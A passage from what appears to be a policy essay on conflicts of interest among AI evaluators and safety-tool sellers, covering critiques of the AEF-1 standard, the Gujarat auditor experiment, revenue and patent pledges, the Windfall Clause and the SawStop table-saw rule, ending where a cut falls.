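Bak-Coleman doubts that the Forum's members are independent. In his first essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (November 2026), he traced their donors and the careers of their staff. He found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if a charity with similar links to BP and Shell paid for environmental inspectors.

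He judges independence by a test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. He expects some to reply that the donors have moved their shares into charitable funds or that former employees have sold theirs, but he argues that the problem is the structure and how the public sees it, whatever the individuals intend.

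The essay shows that connections exist but not that anyone changed a finding because of them, though a conflict of interest does not require that. It also treats very different ties alike. An evaluator whose donor owns shares in OpenAI has a weaker reason to please OpenAI than one that OpenAI pays, particularly if the donor never sees a draft. If every indirect link disqualified an evaluator, few people with experience of frontier AI could do the work. The essay is most persuasive as a case for disclosing donors' holdings, which would let readers tell remote ties from close ones.

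People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He read it and published his second essay in December. He complains that the document is about 19 pages long yet ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest, and that around a third of its 39 references are to work by Forum members.

Bak-Coleman's clearest objection is to the word "simultaneously" in the standard's question about employment. An evaluator could have left the company last month, just finished a consulting contract with it, or received a job offer from it, and still truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks about interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives the example of an assessment of Anthropic in which the answer on simultaneous employment was no, even though one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. He cites METR's own published disclosures,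 so readers could learn about the talks, but the standard's question would not have revealed them.

A second gap involves competitors. AEF-1 stops Anthropic from controlling an evaluator of its own models, but does not expressly stop OpenAI from controlling that evaluator. Bak-Coleman points to Goodfire, which assesses OpenAI and has taken money from Anthropic. If Anthropic still holds shares in Goodfire, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not forbid the arrangement. He adds that neither company's announcement shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He compares this with the rules of two American heart associations, which treat a tie to a competing manufacturer as relevant when they write medical guidelines. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects.

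The Forum's September letter partly closes this gap because it rules out ownership or governance by frontier AI companies in general, though it would probably still allow a minority stake like Anthropic's. But the letter only lists requests, so the Forum would have to add the condition to AEF-1 for evaluators to check themselves against it.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and that it lets evaluators' donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Adding a look-back period, a question about job offers and a list of donors' holdings would answer much of this in a page or so. His remaining objection, that AEF-1 cannot stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation, is harder to meet, because an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a conflict of interest even without shares, a fee or a job offer.

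### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Under all the rules so far, the company being examined can still choose its examiner. Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when it can't. They worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories that might pollute heavily must submit an audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor.

The system already had safeguards. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. Yet regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the results were unreliable. An audit report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), less than the cost of taking the measurements.

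The experiment covered 473 factories in two industrial regions. The researchers chose about half at random for a new system, which ran for two years:

| | Ordinary audits | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors expected | 20% of readings, unannounced |
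| Reward for accuracy | None | 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, in the second year |

Engineering colleges did the repeat measurements, typically within about ten days of the auditor's visit. The colleges were not allowed to audit factories of this kind, so they did not compete with the auditors they checked. In the second year, the average fee stayed the same, but the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

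Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under it, where they were less likely to attract the regulator's attention. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Relative to the repeat measurements, auditors in the new system reported readings 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than auditors in the old one. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings vary.)

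About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories in the new system, and the dirtiest had cut their emissions most. Duflo and colleagues suggest this was because factories expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. Gujarat's regulator reserves its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to lose from an honest audit.

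Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. Even within these firms, reports were more truthful when the factory did not choose or pay the auditor, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The experiment cannot show which part of the new system caused the effect, because it tested all the parts together. Duflo and colleagues have weaker, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus itself helped. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher fees alone would not stop a factory from paying an auditor on the side. Repeat measurements would help less if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win clients. Random assignment would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of honest work. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

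### Using the Gujarat design for safety tools

When sellers choose and pay the testers of AI safety tools, the tests have the same weakness as the old audits. An independent body could instead keep a list of qualified laboratories, exclude any that sell rival products, and assign one at random to each tool. This should be easier than placing evaluators inside AI developers, because a laboratory can test a monitor on recorded runs of AI agents and doesn't need the access that a developer's senior staff have.

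There may be too few testers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members, and at least one, Transluce, has its own product for analysing how AI agents behave. University groups could enlarge the pool, and they could also do the repeat tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

Two teams that measure sulphur dioxide from the same chimney should get similar readings, but two laboratories that test the same AI monitor might get very different detection rates because they chose different examples of bad behaviour. If both use the same examples, a repeat test can expose false reporting but not a poor choice of examples. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make evaluation results informative outside the settings tested.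 Bonuses for agreeing with the repeat test would therefore reward accurate reporting, but someone other than the seller would have to choose the examples and revise them as AI agents change.

Factories in Gujarat also had little choice about taking part, because the regulator could close one that submitted no audit. A seller with a weak monitor would stay out of a voluntary scheme, but large buyers could make a randomly assigned test a condition of purchase, or a law could require one. Lawmakers have begun to consider outside assessment of AI systems more generally. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys American bills, executive actions and industry proposals. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop held by the European Union's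 AI Office on what should make outside evaluators qualified and independent. The Center warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

The Gujarat study doesn't show who would pay into a central pool, because the researchers raised the money themselves. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. The article argues that philanthropy has helped so far but is unpredictable and too small. The proposal concerns assessments of general-purpose AI models, so the contributors would be paying to have themselves examined. A common fund would stop any one company from choosing its evaluator, but the companies could still collectively stop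 funding it if they disliked the results.

For safety tools, the same companies are often the customers, and a customer benefits from knowing whether a monitor works. Research on credit ratings suggests that the customer's interests matter. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia's comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

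Buyers would therefore be the best source of money for testing monitors and filters, with two exceptions. A developer that owns shares in a safety company, as Anthropic did in Goodfire, should have no say over tests of that company's products or its rivals'. The same applies to a developer that sells safety tools itself. Sellers could also pay a fixed fee, as long as the money went to the pool and never directly to the laboratory. The fee would be scaled to their revenue so that it did not shut out start-ups.

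The pool would have to pay for repeat tests as well as the original ones. If a repeat test costs as much as the original, checking 20% of products adds 20% to the bill. Contributions would also need to be fixed several years ahead, so that a company could not cut its payment after a bad result.

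## How a pledge to give up revenue works

Dan Hendrycks could give up his shares in Gray Swan because he had another job. A founder who wants to keep running her safety company can instead make a revenue pledge, which is a promise to give away a stated share of revenue, profit or equity, usually to charity or research. The pledge's effect on her conflict of interest depends on its terms and on whether anyone can enforce them.

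### The parts of a pledge

Suppose Quillmark, the invented seller of monitors, announces that it will give half its profits to AI safety research. That leaves most of the important questions open. A complete pledge would settle seven things:

| Part | What it settles | A possible term for Quillmark |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What makes money due | Any year in which the company makes a profit |
| Base | What the company gives a share of | Profit before tax |
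| Share | How much it gives | 50% |
| Recipient | Who receives the money | A named research fund that nobody at Quillmark controls |
| Duration | How long the promise lasts | Twenty years |
| Verification | Who checks the payments | An outside auditor, who publishes the figures each year |
| Exit | What ends the promise early | Nothing, and any buyer of the company must take it over |

The choice between pledging profit and pledging revenue matters most for a young company. Start-ups often lose money for years while their shares rise in value, so a pledge of profit may cost the founders nothing even as they become rich. A pledge of revenue is harder to avoid. At a profit margin of 10%, giving 5% of revenue costs as much as giving half of profit, but the company also has to pay in years when it makes no profit.

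*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a proposal for sharing extreme profits from AI, warns that managers can also reduce profit on purpose, for example by buying equipment they do not need. It suggests a company's market value as a promising alternative basis for the pledge, because managers can't easily lower it without upsetting shareholders. But the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

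A pledge may take effect on a date, at a level of profit or on a sale. Technology entrepreneurs who join the Founders Pledge, for example, commit to give a percentage of the proceeds when they sell their shares. If the percentage pledged jumps at some level of profit, the company has a reason to keep its profit just below that level. Tax bands avoid this problem by applying each rate only to the income within its band, and a pledge can do the same. A pledge can also cover everything above a cap, as when OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment.

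The choice of recipient can create a new conflict of interest. If Quillmark gives the money to a laboratory that also tests its monitor, the laboratory has a reason to judge the monitor favorably. A time limit can make a pledge narrower than it sounds. Moderna's pledge not to enforce its Covid-19 patents, for instance, applied only while the pandemic continued.

### What a founder keeps

Suppose a founder owns 30% of a company that sells monitors for AI agents. The company takes in $20 million a year and investors value it at eight times revenue, or $160 million, so her stake is worth $48 million. A new rule then requires AI developers to use monitors, and the company's revenue doubles to $40 million. At the same multiple, the company is worth $320 million and her stake $96 million, so the rule has earned her $48 million. Her gain could be much smaller under some pledges:

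| Pledge | Stake before the rule | Stake after the rule | Founder's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $48 million | $96 million | $48 million |
| Half of profit, lapsing on a sale | $48 million | $96 million | About $46.8 million, after donations |
| Half of profit, binding every later owner | $24 million | $48 million | $24 million |
| 80% of her shares, already given away | $9.6 million | $19.2 million | $9.6 million |

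If the pledge lapses on a sale, a buyer will own all the later profit and should be willing to pay the full price. Suppose the company's profit is 10% of revenue. After the rule, it makes a profit of $4 million a year and donates $2 million, and the founder's 30% share of that donation is $600,000. If she sells after two years, the donations have cost her $1.2 million. If the company never makes a profit, the pledge costs her nothing.

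If the pledge binds every later owner, buyers will pay for only half the profit. Whether the pledge survives a sale changes the founder's gain by almost $23 million, even though the company promises the same 50% either way.

A founder who irrevocably gave away 80% of her shares before the rule would own 6% of the company and still gain $9.6 million.

These figures assume that the rule causes the whole rise in revenue, that investors keep paying eight times revenue for a company without a permanent pledge, that the founder can sell at that price, and that the company issues no new shares. They ignore tax, including any deduction for the gift. The figures for the permanent pledge assume that investors care only about profit they can keep.

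The founder's residual interest is what she still stands to gain from the tool's success after honouring the pledge. In the last case it includes $9.6 million, a fifth of the original gain. But Thompson's test compares the gain with her normal income, and if her salary is $200,000, $9.6 million is 48 years' pay. Giving away 80% of her shares may therefore reduce the risk of bias by much less than 80%.

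The residual interest also includes benefits that the pledge doesn't cover. A company with twice the revenue can pay her a higher salary, and its success improves her reputation. If she gives the shares to a foundation she chairs, she can't spend the money on herself, but she still votes the shares and decides who receives grants. She could fund researchers who use her monitor, or groups that campaign for the rule. A disclosure should therefore state how much she still stands to gain and who controls the recipient, as well as the percentage she pledged.

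Investors can have a residual interest too. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss examines company structures meant to put the public interest ahead of profit, including caps on investors' returns. He points out that a cap on returns from shares doesn't limit what an investor may earn by doing business with the company. Large technology companies often invest in start-ups to get early access to their technology or staff. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate investment units in which only 11% put financial returns ahead of such strategic aims.

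### Legal forms, from weakest to strongest

The same promise can take several legal forms. They differ in who would have to agree to undo it:

| Form | Who can undo it |
|---|---|
| Public statement | The company, by changing its mind |
| Company charter | Usually the directors and shareholders, by a vote |
| Contract with the recipient | The company and the recipient together |
| Ownership by a trust or foundation | The trustees, if its founding document allows it |
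| Completed irrevocable gift | Nobody on the donor's side |

This order is approximate because much depends on the drafting. A pledge in a company's charter, its founding legal document, is not necessarily more secure than one in a contract, because the shareholders who vote on changing the charter are usually the people who would gain from dropping the pledge, and someone who buys all the shares can change it alone. A charter provision is much stronger if an independent body must agree to any change.

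If the pledge is a contract, the company needs the recipient's consent to get out of it. A charity that hopes for more donations might consent, so a recipient with other sources of income protects the pledge better.

A foundation that owns a company can receive the company's profits for as long as it holds the shares. Newman's Own, an American food company, passes all its profits to the foundation that owns it. Not all such foundations are charitable, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that the law does not require them to be. Formal control may also be weaker than it looks. Weiss argues that people appointed to protect the public interest may give in to investors or suppliers of computing power if the company would otherwise fail.

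A completed gift is the hardest to undo because the founder no longer owns the asset, but it covers only what she has already given. If the company grants her new shares next year, her financial interest grows again, so she would also need to promise to give away part of any later grant.

### When a court may enforce a promise to give

In American law, a promise normally becomes a binding contract only if each side gives or promises something in return, which lawyers call consideration. A court may therefore refuse to enforce a promise to make a gift. One solution, which O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, is for the body receiving the money to promise to publicise the company's giving and set up charitable programmes. The pledge would then be an ordinary contract.

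Courts can also enforce a promise without consideration under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. It applies if the promiser should have expected someone to act on the promise, someone did, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, gives the example of a mother who promises her son a piece of land. Her promise is binding because he gives up his home elsewhere, moves onto the land and makes substantial improvements.

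The *Restatement* makes promises to charities easier to enforce, because charities do not have to prove that they acted on the promise. In another of its examples, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five yearly payments and dies after making two. The university had continued its fund-raising campaign, so the donor's estate must pay the rest. Some states, including California and New York, still require evidence that the charity or someone else acted because of the promise.

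Quillmark's announcement about "AI safety research" would be hard to enforce on any of these grounds because it names no recipient who could claim the money. If Quillmark promised a particular university 50% of its profits for ten years, and the university hired researchers as a result, the university would have a much stronger case.

### Contreras on patent pledges

The inventor of a safety method can give up income by promising not to enforce her patents, or to enforce them only under stated conditions. The legal scholar Contreras (2015), in *Patent Pledges*, examined promises of this kind across several industries. Patent holders make them voluntarily, to the public or a large part of a market, and without direct payment. He sorted them by motive and considered which ones courts should treat as binding:

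| Motive | Example | Should the pledge be binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Inducement: getting others to adopt a technology | Tesla's 2014 promise not to sue carmakers that use its patents in good faith | Yes |
| Collective action: getting others to make the same pledge | Promises not to sell patents to firms that exist mainly to sue | Usually |
| Voluntary restraint: reassuring regulators, courts or the market | Assurances from Apple, Google and Microsoft to the US Department of Justice in 2012 | Sometimes |
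| Philanthropy: serving a social cause and improving the company's image | Patents that companies offered for environmental use through the Eco-Patent Commons | Seldom |

The last column is his view of what the law should be, and courts may not follow it. His test is whether the company could reasonably expect others to act on its promise. A carmaker might spend years designing a car around Tesla's technology, and would suffer if Tesla broke its promise. He thinks a philanthropic pledge mainly gives people a good opinion of the company, so few would lose anything they had invested if the company broke it.

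By this reasoning, a promise not to enforce patents on an AI monitoring method should bind the patent owner, because developers might build the method into their systems. A general promise to give the licence fees to good causes might not be binding. But the *Restatement* favours promises to charities, so the inventor could make her promise easier to enforce by naming a charity that will plan its budget around the money.

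Existing law may not protect the developers who adopt the method either. Contreras argues in *Patent Pledges Outside Standards Setting Organizations* (2013) that a statement on a company's website lacks the basic elements of a contract, including consideration. A developer that relies on promissory estoppel has to show that it acted on that specific promise, which is difficult if it never read the promise. Contreras has since proposed dropping this requirement where public pledges are common in the market. Maracke and Metzger also doubt that voluntary patent pledges are contracts, and warn that the consequences differ greatly between legal theories, so a pledge needs careful wording.

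Pledges can disappear from the record. In 2011 the Eco-Patent Commons announced that Hitachi had pledged a patent on recycling parts, but did not identify it. By mid-2012 neither Hitachi nor its patent appeared on the project's lists. Under the project's rules Hitachi could not revoke the pledge, but nobody could tell which patent it covered.

Selling the asset that a pledge covers can also put the pledge at risk. The original owner of a patent on a widely used networking technology had promised to license it to anyone for a flat fee of $1,000. A company called N-Data later bought the patent and refused to honour the promise. The FTC accused N-Data of unfair competition in 2008. N-Data settled by agreeing to keep the original terms, so no court decided whether the promise bound the new owner. In 2011, the bankrupt telecommunications company Nortel proposed to sell about 4,000 patents free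 of earlier claims. The buyers agreed to honour Nortel's licensing promises only after other companies objected.

Contreras concludes that the law does not clearly bind a patent's later owner to the pledge. He proposes a public register of patent pledges that buyers can search, with dated copies that companies cannot alter. He expects few companies to use it without a reward, so he suggests protecting those that register from some antitrust claims. A similar register would help with revenue pledges, because companies could otherwise change or remove the terms before any money was due.

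### The Windfall Clause

"The Windfall Clause", a report from researchers at the University of Oxford, proposes that an AI company pledge now to donate part of its profits if those profits ever reach a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. The aim is to share the benefits of AI widely and to help people who lose their work. OpenAI, which might one day owe money under the clause, helped fund the report, and O'Keefe, who co-wrote it, gave an OpenAI address as his contact.

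O’Keefe and colleagues offer a set of profit bands as an illustration, not as a firm proposal. They apply it to an imagined profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when projections put world output at $268 trillion in 2010 dollars:

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in this band that the company gives | Donation on a $5 trillion profit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24.12 billion |
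| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 |

The company would give $488.12 billion, just under 10% of its profit. When the proposal appeared in 2020, the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm whose estimated profits exceeded 0.1% of world output, and O'Keefe's team found no company in history that had passed 1%. The second band has a low rate so that the company starts with small payments, which make it harder to claim later that it never meant the promise to be binding and let the recipients practise spending the money while the sums are modest.

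### Why directors could sign it

Directors have to act in the company's interest, so shareholders might challenge a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts generally defer to directors' business decisions. For donations, the courts also ask whether the amount is reasonable, using the limit on tax deductions for company gifts (10% of taxable income) as a guide.

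O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day the company signs, not by what it eventually pays. They compare it with the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at only $100 million. The options were probably reasonable at the time, even though they eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, which would have been absurd pay for the head of such a small company.

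To estimate the expected cost, the report assumes that a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. It multiplies the value of each future payment by 0.9 for every year of delay and arrives at a cost of $649 million in 2019. Dividing by 1.1 instead, which is the usual way to apply a 10% discount rate, would raise the expected cost to about $1.1 billion. The largest corporate donor of 2015, Gilead Sciences, gave $414 million that year, measured at the same price level. Both estimates cover all future payments, whereas Gilead's figure covers a single year.

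The argument works only for a promise that will probably cost the company little. A company that pledges half of its current profit can't use the argument, and its gifts would far exceed the 10% guide. Directors of a public benefit corporation might find such a pledge easier to defend. A founder who gives away her own shares avoids the problem, because she isn't spending the company's money.

Shareholders could also wait until the money was due and ask a court to stop the payments. According to the report, they would probably fail, even if the payments breached the directors' duties, because Delaware courts rarely take away the contractual rights of an innocent third party. No court has ruled on a promise of this size, and the report includes the caveat that judges might depart from precedent for such an unusual contract.

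### Escaping the clause

A company with trillions of dollars at stake would have strong reasons to look for a way out of its pledge. It might move its profits to a subsidiary, so O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the parent company sign the pledge and count the profits of the whole group. It might pay the money to shareholders first, but companies can lawfully pay dividends only from what is left after their debts, and the donation would be one of those debts.

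Selling the technology to a company not bound by the clause is harder to prevent, but the report argues that the sale price would itself count as profit, so the seller would owe a share of it. The seller's shareholders would also lose money if it accepted less than the technology was worth to it.

That reply is convincing once the windfall is certain, but less so before then. Suppose a signatory owns a technology that has a 1% chance of being worth $10 trillion and is otherwise worthless. A buyer might pay $100 billion for it. In the report's example for 2060, a company owes nothing on its first $268 billion of profit, so a seller with little other profit that year could keep the whole price. The buyer, who isn't bound by the clause, would keep any windfall. To prevent this, the clause would have to bind buyers as well, or require a donation when a company sells a promising technology early.

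Even a perfectly drafted clause works only if courts can enforce it against one of the most powerful organisations in the world. The report suggests giving the recipients shares in the company, making the company pay their legal fees, and letting them use any AI that would give the company an advantage in court. It acknowledges that these measures don't guarantee the rule of law will hold.

Governments could instead tax extreme profits, and a tax would have democratic legitimacy and stronger enforcement. O'Keefe and his co-authors support such taxes but expect most of the money to stay in the country that collects it. They think a voluntary promise to share money worldwide is more achievable in the near term. Companies also have to make that promise early, because they will be less willing to sign once they can see a windfall coming.

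### Credibility and marketing

A pledge can show outsiders something about a founder that they can't observe. *The Informational Value of Patents* describes patent pledges as a way for companies to inform customers, workers and investors about themselves. But a pledge is good evidence of sincerity only if it would be too expensive for an insincere founder to copy. Few people who cared only about money would irrevocably give away 80% of their shares, but a founder who plans to sell her company in two years can easily afford a profit pledge that lapses on a sale.

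The Windfall Clause has a similar weakness. O’Keefe and colleagues say that signing it would send "a convincing, costly signal" of a company's ethical intentions. But their legal argument relies on the clause having a low expected cost, and they acknowledge that a company should be more willing to sign if it is unlikely to earn a windfall. A signature would be most informative if it came from a company close to enormous profits, but that company would also have the strongest reason to refuse.

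According to the report, the company would also gain goodwill from customers, staff and governments as soon as it signed, decades before it might have to pay. One study it cites found that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than those with a poor one. If pledges have even a small effect of this kind, they can pay for themselves. The founder whose profit pledge lapsed on a sale lost $1.2 million in donations. She would recover all of it if the resulting goodwill raised the company's value by 1.25%, from $320 million to $324 million.

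Contreras describes the same calculation for patents. A company with patents of little value is better off pledging them for the publicity than leaving them unused. The Eco-Patent Commons openly advertised the recognition its members would receive, and one of IBM's contributions covered cardboard packaging inserts. Researchers who studied the pledged patents found that they were not substantially less valuable than others held by the same companies, but were somewhat narrower and more derivative than other patents in their technical class.

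A pledge can be useful even when it serves the interests of whoever makes it. Tesla would benefit if more companies built electric cars and charging stations, so it had a reason to keep its patent pledge, and other carmakers could still use the patents. But if a founder pledges revenue to reduce her conflict of interest and keeps her shares, good publicity from the pledge could make those shares more valuable and increase her remaining financial interest. The pledge may also make her feel entitled to be less careful elsewhere, an effect called moral licensing. O'Keefe's team takes this risk seriously but still thinks the Windfall Clause is worthwhile.

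A generous pledge may instead leave a company too little reason to build the tool. The Windfall Clause should weaken this incentive only slightly, because the profits it would take are unlikely and far in the future. A pledge of half of all profit could weaken it more, since investors could fund a competitor that has made no pledge. The Windfall Clause report describes this as a valid concern about its own clause too. It suggests donating shares instead of cash, so that the company could still offer new investors a prior claim on its profits. Weiss warns more generally that unusual company structures may drive away the money and talent that responsible AI development needs.

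A cap on profit can even lead an investor to oppose a safety feature. In Weiss's example, two investors each own half of a start-up that they expect to sell for $100 million. A new safety feature is equally likely to raise the price to $120 million or lower it to $90 million, so on average it adds $5 million. An investor without a cap expects to gain $2.5 million and supports the feature. An investor whose payout is capped at $50 million gains nothing if the price rises and loses $5 million if it falls. He expects to lose $2.5 million, so he has a financial reason to oppose the feature.

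If that investor had instead pledged half of whatever he received, he would expect to gain $1.25 million from the feature and would still have a reason to support it.

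## Safety inventions whose owners gave up or kept their rights

A patent owner who supports a safety rule can gain from licence fees and from the disappearance of cheaper products that fail the new standard. SawStop, an American maker of table saws, was in this position for more than twenty years. Its founder patented a brake that stops a saw blade when it touches skin, and he asked the US government to require that level of protection on every table saw. The company also sued rivals that sold similar systems. In 2024 SawStop offered to give up one of its patents once such a rule took effect. The government dropped the rule in 2025, so the offer never took effect.

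### A brake that other companies did not want

A table saw's spinning blade sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes the wood into it by hand. *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), a proposal from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimates that doctors and hospitals treated about 49,200 blade injuries in 2017. About 9% of them involved an amputation.

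*Statement of Commissioner Robert S Adler* says that Stephen Gass, a patent attorney with a doctorate in physics and his own workshop, began working on the problem in 1999. In his system, the blade carries an electrical signal that changes when a person touches the metal. A brake then slams a block of aluminium into the blade, which stops almost instantly and drops below the table. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* reports that SawStop demonstrated this with a hot dog in place of a finger, which the blade hardly nicked. The article discloses that its writer has owned a SawStop saw for many years.

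The brake usually ruins the blade when it fires, and the user needs about 15 minutes to fit a new blade and brake cartridge. It can also fire by mistake, and the user has to switch it off to cut aluminium or very wet wood, because both conduct electricity.

Gass first tried to license his invention to established manufacturers. Most thought it too expensive and feared lawsuits if it failed, according to Woodworking Network. Richard Trumka, a CPSC commissioner, suspected manufacturers feared that selling one safer saw would expose them to lawsuits over injuries on all their other saws. The Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' trade group, says in *Facts About CPSC’s Proposed Table Saw Rule* that SawStop demanded an 8% royalty, which would have been $40 on a $500 saw. These explanations could all be true.

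Gass and his colleagues then founded SawStop and made the saws themselves. In April 2003 he and others connected with the company petitioned CPSC to require protection against blade injuries on all table saws. He also gave more than $40,000 to California legislators' campaigns as part of a failed effort to pass a state requirement. Many woodworkers saw this as more a safety crusade than a marketing effort, and Gass may have too, but by Thompson's definition he had a conflict of interest whatever his motive.

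### Whose figures the regulator used

CPSC proposed a rule in 2017 and revised it in November 2023. A saw would pass if it cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe that moved towards the blade at one metre per second. The proposal did not require Gass's brake, so a company could use any system that passed the test.

To decide whether the rule was worthwhile, CPSC compared the cost of injuries with the cost of safer saws. It estimated that injuries on bench saws, the small portable type, cost about $2.2 billion a year. With 5.35 million bench saws in use, that came to $411 per saw per year, or $3,503 over a ten-year life at a 3% discount rate. The rule would add $338 to $1,210 to the cost of each bench saw, including the lost value to people who would no longer buy one.

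Much of the evidence on costs came from SawStop and from the manufacturers that opposed the rule:

| | SawStop or its founder | Power Tool Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the price of a bench saw | No more than $150 | $100 to $800, before royalties |
| Cost of redesign and new tooling | About $200,000 for SawStop's first larger saw and $700,000 for its first bench saw | $2 million to $10 million per manufacturer |
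| How often the brake fires | About once in nine years of use | More than once a year |

The second row compares single models with whole companies, which explains some of the gap, but every estimate still favours the side that supplied it. CPSC sensibly based its low cost estimate for bench saws on SawStop's price figure and its high one on the institute's, after adjusting both for inflation. It found a net benefit of $1.28 billion a year with the high costs and $2.32 billion with the low ones.

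SawStop also supplied evidence that the brake works, reporting more than 7,000 activations without a severe injury. CPSC cited this in concluding that the rule would prevent or reduce nearly all severe blade injuries. The strength of this evidence depends on how SawStop heard about the activations, and whether it would have heard about a brake that failed.

CPSC said that, to be cautious, it assumed the technology would remove 90% of injury costs. But the table behind its headline figures counts the full injury cost as savings, both for bench saws ($3,503 each) and for larger saws. With the 90% assumption, the net benefit falls to between about $1.1 billion and $2.1 billion a year, which is still large.

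A more serious doubt concerns the blade guards that the industry's voluntary standard has required since 2010. CPSC's study of injuries in 2017 found that the risk was about seven times higher on saws that did not meet that standard. If the guards caused the whole difference, the standard was already preventing many of the injuries the rule was meant to prevent, and CPSC conceded that the rule's net benefit could then be positive or somewhat negative. But it gave more weight to national figures, which showed no fall in injuries through 2021 even as saws with the new guards replaced older ones. It also noted that more careful people might have bought the newer saws.

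### Who controlled the technology

Bosch, the German toolmaker, developed a competing saw, the REAXX, which used airbag technology to drop the blade out of the way without destroying it. Each $100 cartridge worked twice. SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission in 2015, and in January 2017 the commission barred Bosch from importing the saw because it infringed two SawStop patents. The companies settled in 2018 on undisclosed terms, and Bosch did not bring the saw back. SawStop had used its patents to remove a competing safety device from the market while asking the government to require such devices.

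SawStop had an ordinary business reason to sue, since it had risked building a company around an invention that others turned down. But winning the suit made the rule harder to defend. Businesses, trade associations, saw users and the government's advocate for small business warned that a requirement would in effect create a monopoly. CPSC replied that companies could design their own systems, and that they would have time to do so in the 36 months between the rule's publication and its effective date. CPSC's main example of new competition was Felder, an Austrian company that had developed a system that senses a hand before it reaches the blade. In 2023 Felder offered the system on a saw that cost more than $25,000, while the cheapest bench saws cost about $130.

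CPSC left royalties out of its comparison of costs and benefits. This is standard in economics, because a royalty moves money from the buyer to the patent owner, and society as a whole loses nothing. But the royalty is one of the most important figures for judging a conflict of interest, and CPSC said it could not estimate the amount. The agency also had no power to license the patents or control prices.

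An 8% royalty on all bench saws sold under the rule would bring in roughly $13 million a year. This assumes that manufacturers would sell about 419,000 saws a year, as in CPSC's low-cost estimate, at $400 each, CPSC's estimate for the cheapest models. The true figure could be very different, because the royalty rate comes from SawStop's opponents and dates from an earlier negotiation, and SawStop would not pay itself for its own saws.

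SawStop would also gain from a rule that earned it no royalties. Its cheapest saw cost $900 in 2023, roughly $770 more than the cheapest bench saw. If the rule raised the price of the cheapest bench saws to $400, the gap would shrink to $500, and customers who care mainly about price would have less reason to avoid SawStop.

The commissioners approved the 2023 proposal by three votes to one. CPSC's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2023) include statements from two commissioners who disagreed about the patents. Peter Feldman, who voted against, said CPSC did not know the status of most of SawStop's patents, who else held relevant ones, or what a licence would cost. Trumka replied that rivals might already have what they needed. Bosch, Hitachi and two other large manufacturers had developed safety technology in a joint venture, and he suspected they were choosing not to use it. He wrote to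 them, SawStop and SawStop's parent company to ask what rights they held.

Feldman (2023) wrote to SawStop and its German parent, TTS, which had bought it in 2017, to ask for a list of relevant patents, SawStop's past licences and a copy of the settlement with Bosch. He also asked whether the companies would give competitors the necessary rights for free, or license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, if CPSC adopted the rule. In 2019 a TTS executive had told CPSC that the company would not work out a licence until doing so no longer looked like "a futile exercise". TTS could reasonably see little point in negotiating over a rule that might never exist, but the delay meant CPSC had to judge the rule without knowing what the rule's chief supporter would charge.

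### The offer of February 2024

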